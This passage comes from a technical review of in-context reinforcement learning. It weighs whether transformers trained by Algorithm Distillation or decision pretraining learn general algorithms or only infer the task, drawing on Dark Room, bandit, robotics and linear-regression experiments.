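The transformer improves at test time because the source improved, even though the third step does not reward it for doing well. Later actions in a history tend to be better than earlier ones, so an accurate guess at the next action is often slightly better than the actions already recorded. The stretches of history must be long enough to contain some progress. Laskin and colleagues found that near-optimal learning required stretches of two to four episodes, and that the first signs of improvement appeared at about one.

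### The Dark Room

The simplest navigation problem in the Algorithm Distillation paper is the Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with one hidden goal square. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre. At each step it moves one square or stays put, and it observes only its own coordinates. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal and 0 otherwise. The goal stays in place from one episode to the next, so each of the 81 possible goal squares defines one task.

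The other environments build on the same idea. One is a 17 by 17 room that gives a reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 tasks. In Watermaze, the agent sees a three-dimensional pool through a camera and looks for a hidden platform that can be anywhere.

The transformer improved with experience in all four environments. It matched an RL² agent trained for a billion steps in the grid rooms and came within 13% of RL² in Watermaze. Dark Key-to-Door is the clearest test of unseen tasks, because fewer than 2,000 of its 6,561 tasks appeared in training. The transformer was still close to optimal there. Improvement on the test tasks depended heavily on the number of training tasks. Transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 key-and-door tasks did not improve, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat,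 and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer on equally long stretches of recordings from experts only. Its performance stayed flat or fell in both Dark Rooms and in Watermaze. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, because episodes there start at random squares and the agent sometimes landed beside the key. So a long memory is not enough unless the recordings also show an agent getting better. In another test, the researchers filled the record in advance with episodes from the source, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-trained transformer roughly maintained the performance level of those episodes, while the one trained on learning histories kept improving until it was near-optimal, and did so faster when the episodes it started with were better.

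### One reward gives the goal away

Sam Marks objected in 2022 that none of this requires a general learning algorithm. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in their goal square, and identifying one square out of 81 takes log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. The first unrewarded square rules out one candidate, which provides about 0.02 bits, and the first reward provides all the remaining information. Until that reward, the agent can wander more or less at random. Afterwards, it only needs to return to where it was last rewarded.

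Marks suspected that the transformer had learned little more than this rule, perhaps with a few refinements, such as moving to another part of the room after an episode without reward or acting as clumsily as the agent in the record.

Marks's rule doesn't depend on having seen the goal square in training, because the square's coordinates are in the record. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) held back one in ten of the 81 goals, and their distilled agents still improved on those. This result rules out a stored list of training goals but is consistent with Marks's rule, which amounts to task inference with a prior that covers every square in the room.

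Marks could also account for the failure of the expert-trained transformer. In expert recordings every episode reaches the goal, so the rewards hardly vary and using them would not help the network predict actions. It can infer the goal's location from the expert's path. At test time its context contains only its own first guess, which it probably treats as an expert's path and repeats. Laskin and colleagues give the compatible explanation that the agent has to explore but was never trained on examples of exploration.

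Marks said it would be strong evidence for a general algorithm if an agent trained on Dark Room tasks learned, in context, a non-trivially different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. The Dark Key-to-Door agent doesn't meet this standard, because it trained on key-and-door tasks.

Other readers pointed to Watermaze, where the agent has no coordinates to copy and must find its way by sight. This counts against the literal rule, but the only unknown is still a single location, and coloured wall patterns help the agent remember it, so a rule that uses remembered views instead of coordinates could work. Another reply was that a simple explanation of these results doesn't show that no algorithm was distilled, and that wider training tasks would be a better test of what transformers can learn. In *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, Víctor Levoso Fernández proposed to settle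 the dispute by training small transformers in the same way and working out what their circuits compute. The document is a plan for these experiments, so it isn't evidence for either reading.

### Learning faster than the source

The transformer needed much less experience on a new task than the source algorithm it had copied, although the source ended up performing slightly better. This looks like a good answer to Marks, because a transformer that was only imitating a slow learner should be slow too.

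Much of the transformer's speed comes from how Laskin and colleagues recorded the training data. In the grid rooms, the source ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, all updating the same weights. The researchers saved each copy's experience as a separate history, so each history shows one copy's episodes but the improvement came from the experience of all 100. They also tried a source with one copy and kept every tenth episode, which shortened each history from 2,000 episodes to 200. The transformer trained on these histories also learned much faster than the source, but dropping episodes had already made the improvement in the data ten times faster.

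The source also has more to learn, because it starts with random weights and must discover both how to walk to a square and which square to walk to. Walking works the same way in every Dark Room task, so the transformer can store that skill in its weights during training and then only has to find the goal. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports a similar gap in other grid worlds. A meta-trained transformer often went straight to the reward after encountering it once, and it beat two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that had the same data. The paper attributes this to what the transformer had already learned about this kind of task. The task inference account predicts fast adaptation on familiar kinds of task, so the transformer's speed is poor evidence against Marks.

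### What a perfect copy would do

Ma and colleagues derive what the transformer would learn from unlimited data. Write x for the record so far, a for the next action and M for the task. The log loss is lowest when the transformer's probability for each action is

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where P(a | x, M) is the chance that the source takes action a after record x in task M. This is the posterior-weighted average again, with actions in place of outcomes. Ma and colleagues conclude that Algorithm Distillation learns posterior sampling: the transformer implicitly infers the task and then acts as the source would act in it.

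There is a catch, because nobody tells the source which task it is in either. If its action depends only on the record x, then P(a | x, M) is the same for every M and moves outside the sum. The posterior probabilities that remain add up to one, and the formula reduces to

π(a | x) = P(a | x)

which is just the source algorithm. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, state the result in this form. The ideal copy of an algorithm that uses only the visible history is that algorithm, whatever the distribution of training tasks. It needs no knowledge of which tasks are common.

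This holds if the transformer's context contains everything the source used, but in the Dark Room it contains only a few episodes. The source's weights also reflect all the earlier episodes and the experience of 99 other copies, so the source may head straight for a goal that never appears in the transformer's context. To predict that action well, the transformer has to infer the goal from whatever evidence it has, so its best prediction again depends on the posterior over tasks. The gaps in the recordings that make the transformer faster than its source therefore also push it towards task inference.

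Ma and colleagues also show that the learned procedure can depend closely on the form of the training histories. They trained transformers on bandit histories in which 50 meaningless steps with no reward interrupted the useful pulls. A transformer with a short context lost its early experience and had to explore again. One with a context longer than the training histories coped with 50 meaningless steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. A version that compressed old experience into a small memory did about as well as the source algorithm at every length tested.

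### Reversing the best slot machines

The bandit test in Laskin and colleagues, which has ten slot machines and 100 pulls, is harder for Marks to explain. In training, the reward was more likely to come from the odd-numbered machines 95% of the time, while in testing it was more likely to come from the even-numbered ones just as often. The source algorithm was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus for machines it has rarely tried, then pulls the highest-scoring one.

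The distilled transformer and an RL² agent both learned reliably on problems like those in training. Only the distilled transformer learned reliably on the reversed problems, where it scored nearly as well as UCB. The transformer trained on expert data did poorly on both kinds of problem.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that memorised training tasks cannot explain this result. In *Reward Is Enough*, a study of language models that improve from numerical rewards in their prompts, they write that the only plausible hypothesis left seems to be that the network runs some reinforcement learning algorithm as it processes its record.

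They are right about memorisation, but it isn't the only alternative. An agent could treat each machine as the broad agent did, with a uniform prior over its payout rate, and use the resulting estimates to decide what to pull. It would have memorised no task, but would infer which of infinitely many bandit problems it faces. This inference doesn't depend on whether the good machines have odd or even numbers, so the agent would pass the reversed test as easily as the ordinary one.

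Even an agent that had learned the lopsided training distribution could pass, because reversed problems were rare in training but still possible. Suppose for simplicity that the good machines pay 90% of the time and the others 10%, and that the good ones are odd in 95% of problems and even in the rest. The agent starts at 19 to 1 in favour of odd. A loss on an odd machine is nine times as likely if the good machines are even, so one loss brings the odds to 19 to 9 and a second brings them to 19 to 81, an 81% probability that the even machines are the good ones.

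The RL² agent failed because it could earn most of the available reward while handling the even-machine problems badly. Those problems made up about a twentieth of its training. The distilled transformer was instead trained to predict UCB's pulls. UCB tries every machine early on, whichever ones usually pay, so every history included pulls of even machines. If the record holds all the pulls and payouts that UCB used, the ideal copy is UCB itself, which does not favor odd-numbered machines.

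The result is therefore good evidence that the transformer's procedure didn't depend much on which machines usually paid in training. UCB is a general method for bandits with fixed payout rates, so learning it is more than learning to recognise the training problems. But inference over all such bandits would produce much the same behaviour, and reversing the machines still gives a bandit with fixed payout rates. A test of greater generality would have to change the kind of problem, as Marks's proposed test does. Another way to do this would be to make a machine's payout depend on the previous pull.

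### Robots, mazes and video games

Later work tried the method on tasks that differ more from one another. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 87 tasks from four collections: walking robots, a robot arm, a pair of robot hands and simulated industrial control.

Recording real learning runs on so many tasks is expensive, so they imitated learning with noise. They took a demonstrator, a policy already skilled at the task, and mixed its actions with random ones:

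action = (1 − ε) × demonstrator's action + ε × random action

Each recording starts with the noise level ε at 1, so the actions are entirely random. ε then falls gradually to 0, which leaves only the demonstrator's actions. Rewards rise much as they do in a learning history, but the recording contains no learning, so the transformer has no learning algorithm to copy. Each action depends on the demonstrator for that task and on the current noise level, and the best prediction averages over the tasks and noise levels that fit the record. Minimizing the training loss on this kind of data therefore requires task inference.

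Starting from an empty record, Vintix improved over successive episodes on its training tasks until it nearly matched the demonstrators. It also did well when Polubarov and colleagues changed gravity by 10%, made the robots move through a thicker medium, or set the industrial controls to values of 80 to 100 after training on 0 to 75. However, it took longer to adapt to the altered robots, and its final performance was slightly lower on the altered industrial tasks.

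Vintix did worse on entirely new tasks. It reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door and 31% at opening a door inward with two hands. It did no better than random actions at picking an object from a bin, and worse than random at a task with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues write that the model cannot yet handle significantly new tasks, and point out that even studies of toy problems had trained on many more tasks than Vintix's 87. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) describe Algorithm Distillation's performance on unseen tasks as limited, and they switched to a different training method for the successor model.

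In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), Schmied, Paischer and colleagues compared Algorithm Distillation with their own agent and several other methods. Their agent stores past experience outside the network and looks up the pieces that resemble its present situation, favouring those from episodes with high returns. In Dark Rooms of up to 40 by 20 squares, with 80 training goals and 20 held-out ones, it improved most, while Algorithm Distillation made little progress, especially in the larger rooms. In mazes, only their agent improved over 30 attempts. Some of its advantage comes from the preference for successful episodes, which the designers built in by hand.

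Schmied and colleagues then moved to two sets of robot tasks and to Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They trained on 12 of the games and tested on the other four. Testing on held-out games and robot tasks is closer to what Marks asked for. No method, including Algorithm Distillation, improved with experience on either.

The failure doesn't show that the transformers relied on task inference, though. In these robot tasks and games, unlike in the Dark Room, the agent can get most of the information it needs from the screen or its sensor readings. A transformer can then predict the source's actions quite well without looking at earlier episodes, so training does little to make it learn from them. Laskin and colleagues had avoided the Atari games partly for this reason. Schmied and colleagues suggest that 12 games may also be too few, since a new game is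 then out of distribution, and nobody knows how much variety would be enough. They also consider it unclear, even for the grid worlds where agents do improve, how far an agent is learning to learn and how far it is copying from its record.

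## The decision-pretrained transformer as a posterior sampler

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the actions of an expert that knows which task it is in, whereas Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to copy a learner that doesn't. They proved that under ideal conditions their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) performs posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a task from its posterior and acts optimally for that task. Such an agent adapts only by inferring the task. In experiments, though, the trained network also solved tasks that its training distribution excluded.

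### Training on the optimal action

The method has five steps.

1. The training program draws a task from the training distribution.
2. It collects a dataset of interactions with that task, using any policy, even random actions. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.
3. It separately draws a query state and looks up the optimal action there for this task.
4. The transformer reads the dataset and the query state and outputs a probability for each action. Training uses log loss, with the optimal action as the label. It predicts again after every entry of the dataset, so it practises with short records as well as long ones.
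5. The researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks. In an offline test, it receives a fixed dataset and takes the action it considers most probable. In an online test, it starts with an empty dataset, samples its actions from its output probabilities, and adds each finished episode to the dataset.

The network with the lowest average loss gives each action the probability

π(a | s, D) = Σ_M P(M | D) π*_M(a | s)

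where D is the dataset, s the query state and π*_M the optimal policy for task M. The matching formula for Algorithm Distillation reduced to the source algorithm, because the source's actions depended only on the visible record. A DPT's labels depend on the task itself, so the posterior stays in the formula. If each task has one optimal action in each state, the network's output for an action is the posterior probability that this action is optimal.

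Ortega and colleagues had already shown that imitating an expert who knows the task leads to Thompson sampling. Lin and colleagues add that this holds even if a poor policy collected the data.

### Why sampling leads to exploration

This training doesn't reward the network for gathering information. The network doesn't act during training, and each label is the best action for an agent that already knows the task. The network explores at test time because it samples each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best, so its choices vary while it is uncertain.

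Suppose machine A always pays out half the time. Machine B pays out 90% of the time in 40% of the training tasks and 10% of the time in the rest. With an empty dataset, the ideal network assigns a probability of 0.4 to B being the better machine. If it always took the more probable action, it would only ever pull A and learn nothing about B. If it samples instead, it tries B on 40% of first pulls. A win on B raises that probability to 0.86, and a loss lowers it to 0.07, so the network soon settles on one machine.

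Posterior sampling isn't Bayes-optimal, however, because it only tries actions that might be the best one. In the problem with eleven slot machines, the eleventh revealed which of the others paid 5 but never paid the most itself, so it would never appear as a label, and a perfectly trained DPT would never pull it. It would try the other ten machines in random order and earn 11 on average over five pulls. The RL² agent, which pulled the eleventh machine first, earned about 20.6.

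### The equivalence theorem

Lee and colleagues' theorem compares the trained network with a posterior sampler whose prior is the training distribution, when both start with the same dataset in the same task. The theorem states that, under four assumptions, any given sequence of states and actions in an episode is equally likely from either agent.

1. Training covers every situation the network will meet, so that the posterior is always defined.
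2. The network fits the training distribution exactly.
3. The actions in the training datasets depend only on what had already happened in the task, and not on hidden knowledge of it. Lee and colleagues call such datasets compliant.
4. The network also receives the states it has visited and the actions it has taken so far in the current episode, and it has trained with such sequences.

The fourth assumption matters because a posterior sampler draws one task and keeps it for a whole episode. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor, ten squares from either end, with the goal equally likely to be at each end. A posterior sampler picks an end and walks there in ten steps. A network that draws a new task at every step moves back and forth and takes about 100 steps on average to reach an end. If the network also receives its earlier actions as input, it treats them as optimal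 actions for the task it drew. After one step to the left, only the left-hand goal fits, so it keeps going left. Bandits have no multi-step episodes, so the assumption makes no difference there. In their navigation experiments, Lee and colleagues used a network without this extra input, which only approximates posterior sampling.

Under compliance, the posterior doesn't depend on how the data was collected. Actions chosen by someone who knew the task would themselves be evidence about it, but if a random policy or an ordinary learning algorithm chose them, only the rewards and next states are evidence. Lee and colleagues also prove that all compliant ways of collecting data give the same ideal network, as long as they can produce the same datasets.

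Lin and colleagues drop the assumption of an exact fit and bound the gap in total reward between the network and Thompson sampling after a finite amount of training. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training histories, provided that some setting of the weights represents Thompson sampling well. It grows with the mismatch between the training datasets and the histories that Thompson sampling would produce, and this mismatch can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the data come from random pulls of two machines and the algorithm to imitate makes one definite choice at each step, the factor that measures the mismatch doubles with every pull and exceeds a million after 20 pulls. Lin and colleagues suggest adding some histories from a good algorithm to the training data.

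### The regret bound and its factor C

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. From the theorem and a known result about posterior sampling, Lee and colleagues derive a bound on the network's expected regret over K episodes:

expected regret ≤ C × H^(3/2) × S × √(A K), up to constant and logarithmic factors

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The total loss grows with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K increases. C is at least the largest ratio, over all tasks, of a task's probability in testing to its probability in training.

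C enters through one line of algebra. Write R(M) for the expected regret in task M. Then

Σ_M P_test(M) R(M) = Σ_M [P_test(M) / P_train(M)] P_train(M) R(M) ≤ C Σ_M P_train(M) R(M)

The known result bounds the last sum, which is the average regret on the training distribution. If training used 80 goal squares equally often, C is 1 when testing does the same and 80 when testing uses only one of them.

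If testing uses 20 squares that never served as goals in training, each has a test probability of 1/20 and a training probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no limit. Even a little training on these squares would make the ratio finite. If the training program had picked one of the 20 in 1% of cases, each would have had a training probability of 0.0005, and C would have been 100.

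The bound only limits how badly the network can do, so an infinite C doesn't mean the network will fail. Its performance on an excluded task depends on how it generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Bandits with new kinds of reward

Lee and colleagues first trained the network on bandits with five machines. Each machine's average payout was uniformly random between 0 and 1, and individual payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. In 200 new bandits of this kind, the network matched Thompson sampling when it had to choose a machine based on a fixed dataset. Online, over 500 pulls, it matched both Thompson sampling and UCB.

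The network still did well when the payouts had higher or lower variance than in training, and when the machines paid only 0 or 1.

These rewards are new, but an exact posterior sampler with the training prior would also handle them. It would treat each 0 or 1 as a noisy reading of the machine's average payout, which still lies between 0 and 1, the range the prior covers. For a machine that pays half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.3, so the sampler would give each pull about 2.8 times the correct weight and sometimes commit to a machine too early. But it would still estimate the right quantity, so this success doesn't show that the network learned more than task inference.

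The robustness also depends on how the transformer is trained. Lin and colleagues trained a transformer on optimal actions for five machines that gave rewards of 0 or 1, and it closely followed Thompson sampling over 200 pulls. But in their early experiments, trained transformers generalised poorly when the reward distribution shifted or the runs became longer.

Lee and colleagues' next experiment used linear bandits. Each of ten machines had two fixed features, and each task had two hidden weights. A machine's average payout was the sum of its features, each multiplied by the corresponding weight, so pulling one machine gave information about all the others. The network didn't receive the features. Its training datasets came from a version of Thompson sampling that learned about each machine separately.

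The network clearly outperformed the algorithm that produced its data and nearly matched LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features in advance. The labels made this possible by showing, across a million training examples, which machines tend to be good together. Lee and colleagues prove a corresponding regret bound that grows with the number of features, whereas the usual bound for Thompson sampling grows with the square root of the number of machines.

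Learning the structure is an achievement of training, but it also narrows the prior. The test bandits came from the training distribution and had the same features. An exact sampler with this prior would make confident mistakes if the features changed, much as agents trained on slot machines with linked payout rates did worse when the rates were independent.

### The 20 held-out goals

Lee and colleagues also used a Dark Room, with a 10 by 10 grid of squares and episodes of 100 steps. They trained the network on 80 of the 100 possible goals and tested it on the other 20. The training datasets contained random actions, and the query squares came from the whole room.

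In the offline test, the network received random data from a held-out task. The total reward in these data averaged 1.1, and the network then earned 61.5 on average. An agent that walked straight to the goal would earn about 92, averaged over the whole room. Whenever the data included a step onto the goal, the network took a direct path there, so much of the shortfall probably comes from random data that did not include such a step. The network was close to optimal when it received data from an expert.

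Online, it also solved the held-out tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with higher returns than an RL² agent. It performed similarly on the held-out and training goals. However, the data for the 20 held-out goals also served as the validation set, so the results could be somewhat inflated if the researchers used it to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

In a variant of the task, Lee and colleagues kept the goal in one corner but shuffled the effects of the five actions, so that "left" might move the agent up. The network had to infer from its data what each action did. Given 100 random steps, it found the optimal policy for all 20 held-out shuffles.

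An exact posterior sampler over the training tasks could do none of this. Suppose its data include a reward on a held-out square. None of the 80 training goals would produce a reward there, so each has a likelihood of zero. A goal on the held-out square would produce the reward, but its prior is zero. The product of prior and likelihood is therefore zero for every goal, and the posterior is undefined.

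*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a DPT as forming a posterior that concentrates on the true test task as data accumulate. If the prior covers only the training tasks, this can't be literally true for a held-out goal, which has zero prior probability. The network's success on held-out goals doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the theorem's first assumption fails for data from those goals.

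### A smoothed prior or a rule for using rewards

One explanation is that the network still infers the task, but with a smoothed effective prior that spreads from the 80 training goals to the squares between them. The training goals covered four fifths of the room, so the gaps were small. With a uniform prior over all 100 squares, C would be 5 for the held-out goals, and the regret bound would apply again.

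The other explanation is that the network learned to compare its coordinates with those of the last reward and move toward them. This is Sam Marks's rule for Algorithm Distillation, with direct walking added, and it works for any square.

The training labels give some support to the second explanation. Staying put is the right action only on the goal square. The 20 held-out squares appeared as query squares in training but never as goals, so the right action there was always to leave. The network scored about as well on these goals as on the others, so it must usually have stayed on them once the data showed a reward there. It seems to have learned how the right action depends on the location of the reward, and this seems to have outweighed what it had learned about those particular squares.

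A test without rewards in the data could separate the two explanations. On a held-out square with an empty dataset, a sampler with a uniform prior over the room would stay with probability 1 in 100. A network that had kept the training prior and added a rule for using rewards would never stay. If the network never stayed before a reward but did stay after one, no single prior could describe it, because data can't raise a probability from zero. Lee and colleagues report returns but not these probabilities.

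Either way, the held-out goals are unseen tasks but not out-of-distribution ones, because every test task still has one fixed goal in the same room. A test of general learning would need substantially different tasks, such as one where the goal moves after each visit. The results show that the network generalises beyond its training tasks, which is consistent with both explanations.

A DPT can also generalise poorly within the task family. In Schmied and colleagues' Dark Rooms, a DPT, like Algorithm Distillation, made little progress on held-out goals. In the largest room, the 80 training goals cover only a tenth of the squares, so a smoothed prior would have much wider gaps to fill. However, goals are also harder to find in a larger room, so sparse training goals may not be the cause.

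A network can also reach held-out goals without optimal-action labels. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* trained a transformer on recordings that mixed optimal actions with random ones. The optimal actions weren't marked, but training gave more weight to actions that seemed better than the recorded policy's average. On 20 held-out Dark Room goals, this agent started below a DPT and Algorithm Distillation but soon overtook both. It reached these goals even though the equivalence theorem doesn't cover this kind of training.

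### Testing for any prior at all

The smoothed-prior explanation would be hard to refute if it allowed any prior. This problem arises in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, which tests transformers on linear prediction tasks. The transformers did better outside their training distribution than the exact Bayesian predictor for that distribution, because they had failed to match that predictor. The study does not establish what prior, if any, would produce their performance.

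*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that don't require knowing the prior. In these tests, a network counts as a posterior sampler if some prior, together with some fixed way of acting in each task, reproduces its action probabilities. That prior could be a smoothed version of the training set.

Their first test uses the fact that a posterior sampler for ordinary bandits needs only the number of pulls and the total reward of each machine. Its action probabilities shouldn't change if the same pulls arrive in a different order, or if the individual rewards change while the totals stay the same. Chen and colleagues sorted the pulls from the lowest reward to the highest, or replaced each machine's rewards with values scattered around their average. They ran 56 such tests on DPTs in three kinds of bandit, with 5,000 datasets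 in each test. The action probabilities changed systematically in every test. The weakest result would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries.

A Bayesian who expects payout rates to drift would also fail the sorting test, since sorted rewards look like they came from a machine whose payout rate is rising. Chen and colleagues therefore built a version of the model whose output does not depend on the order of its data. This version passed the sorting test automatically, but it still failed when they replaced the individual rewards.

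The second test is the martingale property, which Falck and colleagues had used on language models. If a network generates further pulls and rewards from its own predictions, its action probabilities should stay the same on average. An ordinary DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants that do. The first learned to predict the optimal action and its reward, and it failed every test. This failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an exact Bayesian that generated data this way would probably fail too. It would be too optimistic, since a machine's expected payout is higher if we assume that it is the best one. With two unknown machines and uniform priors, each machine has an expected payout rate of 1/2 overall but 2/3 if it is the better one.

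The second variant avoids this problem. It learned to predict the next pull and its reward in histories produced by Thompson sampling, and it failed 78 of 80 tests. Yet its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in bandits like those of Lee and colleagues. An agent can therefore have about the same regret as a posterior sampler without being one, so the close match in Lee and colleagues' bandit results is weak evidence for posterior sampling.

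These tests show that the networks are not exact posterior samplers under any prior, at least for rewards of the usual kinds. They don't show that the networks are far from posterior sampling, because with 5,000 datasets even a small bias produces a clear failure. The failure of a smoothed prior also doesn't establish general learning, since a rough approximation to task inference would fail the same tests. Chen and colleagues tested only bandits, and the Dark Room network could differ.

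### Data from an expert can mislead the network

Compliance matters in practice. Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, trained DPTs on bandits with three machines, using two kinds of dataset. In the first, the policy that collected the data slightly favoured the best machine, and the noise in the rewards varied widely between tasks. In the second, the policy pulled the best machine most of the time, and the noise was always low. They tested the networks online with increasingly noisy rewards. Regret rose with the noise after both kinds of training, and the problem was worse after the second.

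The likely reason is that the pulls in the second kind of dataset indicate which machine is best. On average, the policy pulled the best machine 87% of the time and each of the others 7% of the time, so a pull alone makes a machine 13 times as likely to be the best as either of the others. At test time, the network makes the pulls itself, and its first pull is a guess. A network that had learned the training distribution perfectly would treat that guess as if the policy had made it. Before taking the reward into account, it would assign an 87% probability to the machine it had just pulled being the best.

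This failure of task inference comes from a false assumption about the data, and more accurate inference would not prevent it. The same assumption can help when the data do come from an expert. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on datasets that favoured the best machine, and it did better than their original network when tested offline on datasets with the same bias.

Yang and Chen tried to reduce the damage by adding a curiosity term to the loss. A second network predicts each machine's average payout, and the loss rewards the transformer for giving more probability to machines whose payouts this network predicts badly. With this term, regret rose more slowly as noise increased, particularly after training on the expert's data, but the advantage faded in the noisiest bandits. They conclude that curiosity can't replace better data, and that the principled solution would be to model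 the posterior uncertainty at each step.

### Vintix II

Polubarov and colleagues switched to the DPT method for *Vintix II*, a model with 928 million parameters. They trained it on 209 tasks from ten collections, including robot control, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings, and held out another 46 tasks.

The training labels are a skilled demonstrator's actions on each task. Many of these tasks have continuous actions, such as the force on each joint of a robot. The network can't list a probability for every possible action, so it learns to turn random numbers into actions. Repeated draws give a range of actions that reflects the network's uncertainty.

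Polubarov and colleagues score the model on a scale where random actions earn 0% and the demonstrator earns 100%. With 2,500 steps of demonstrator data from a held-out task, the model scored 102% in driving, 100% and 92% in two collections of control problems, and 78% in managing energy use across buildings. It scored 63 percentage points higher than the first Vintix model had with demonstrations on new tasks with a robot arm, and 17 points higher on new tasks with a pair of robot hands.

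The model also ran on the held-out tasks with an empty record. In eight of the ten collections, it did about as well as it did with 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. It did clearly worse in the other two, the robot arm and the robot hands. The performance in the eight collections is impressive, but it is ambiguous as evidence of adaptation, because the new tasks may be so similar to the training tasks that behaviour learned in training is already nearly good enough. The held-out walking robots, for example, are versions of the training robots with different physical parameters.

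Polubarov and colleagues present as evidence of posterior sampling that the model's actions become less varied as its record grows from zero to 500 steps, but almost any agent that becomes more confident with data would show this. The training data also violate compliance, because they mix random noise with the actions of a demonstrator who had already mastered the task. The network can therefore learn to infer the task from the actions in its record. This works when the record comes from a demonstrator but can mislead the network when it has to explore for itself, which may contribute to the weak exploration that Polubarov and colleagues report as a limitation.

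The model can't attempt tasks from an entirely new collection, because each group of tasks with the same sensors and actions has its own input and output layers. A robot with a different body would have no such layers.

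## Linear regression and the task-diversity threshold

The Dark Room results couldn't show whether the network had a prior wider than its training set or had learned a rule that needs no list of tasks. Linear regression is a simpler test. It leaves out exploration because the network only makes predictions, but both candidate solutions have exact formulas, so researchers can measure how far a trained network is from each.

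In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues defined each task by a weight vector of eight hidden numbers, separate from the network's own weights. Each input is a list of eight random numbers. Its label is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the matching entry of the weight vector, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A transformer reads up to 16 inputs in sequence and predicts each label from the earlier inputs and their labels.

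Before training, the researchers drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Every training sequence used one of these M vectors with fresh inputs and noise, so no sequence repeated even though the tasks did. The researchers tested the transformer on new sequences from the training tasks and on sequences from new weight vectors drawn from the same Gaussian.

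### Two exact estimators

The first estimator is optimal when the task is one of the M training tasks. It treats them as equally likely at the start and then weights each by how well it fits the examples:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i ∝ exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ² )

Here w_i is the i-th training weight vector, w_i·x_j is its noiseless label for input x_j, and σ² is the noise variance. This estimator is called discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE). It is the narrow agent from the slot machine example, with weight vectors in place of payout rates.

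The second estimator is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their labels and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not include the training tasks. With a single weight, the formula becomes Σ x_j y_j / (Σ x_j² + σ²), which is the ordinary best-fitting slope shrunk towards zero, with less shrinkage as examples accumulate. Ridge regression is optimal for new tasks drawn from the Gaussian.

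Suppose each task has one weight, training used only the weights +1 and −1, and the noise variance is again 0.25. The network sees one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The weight +1 gives an error of 0.5 and the weight −1 gives an error of 1.5, so the ratio of their likelihoods is exp(−0.25/0.5) to exp(−2.25/0.5), or about 55 to 1. The dMMSE estimate of the weight is (55 − 1)/(55 + 1), or 0.96, and the ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 0.25), or 0.40.

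As with the slot machines, the narrower prior improves predictions on training tasks but worsens them on others. After ten examples with x = 1 and labels that average 0.5, ridge estimates a weight of 0.49, while dMMSE assigns all its posterior probability to a weight of 1.

### Where the transformer leaves dMMSE

With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of dMMSE. The transformer was close to optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. With more training tasks, its error moved away from that of dMMSE and towards that of ridge, and it did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

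dMMSE also approaches ridge as the number of tasks grows, since the training tasks fill more of the space, but it does so far more slowly. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge on new tasks and dMMSE was still clearly worse. The training set was therefore not dense enough to explain the transformer's success. To test this further, Raventós and colleagues moved step by step from one training weight vector to another and measured the error along the way. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer did as badly as dMMSE midway between two tasks. With 2¹⁵, it matched ridge there.

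This success came with higher error on the training tasks than dMMSE, whose error there is the lowest possible. More training might close this gap, since each additional sequence from the same M tasks is further evidence that no other tasks exist. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences while keeping the tasks fixed.

With fewer than about 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra data moved the transformer closer to dMMSE. With about 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, it moved the transformer closer to ridge, even on the training tasks. The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which the direction changes. Training for twice as many steps gave the same threshold as doubling the data in each step. In the standard run of 128 million sequences, each task near the threshold supplied about 4,000 to 8,000 sequences, so the transformer had plenty of opportunity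 to learn the tasks individually. Researchers have since reported comparable thresholds in image classification and in decision problems.

Raventós and colleagues also tested a smoothed version of dMMSE, replacing each of the M points in its prior with a small Gaussian whose width they chose to work best on new tasks. At moderate numbers of tasks, the transformer still did better than this estimator, so smoothing around each training task doesn't fully explain its performance. The test doesn't rule out every kind of smoothing, however. A single Gaussian fitted to all the training tasks would be close to the distribution they came from, so its optimal estimator would be close to ridge.

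### Weight decay, model size and dimension
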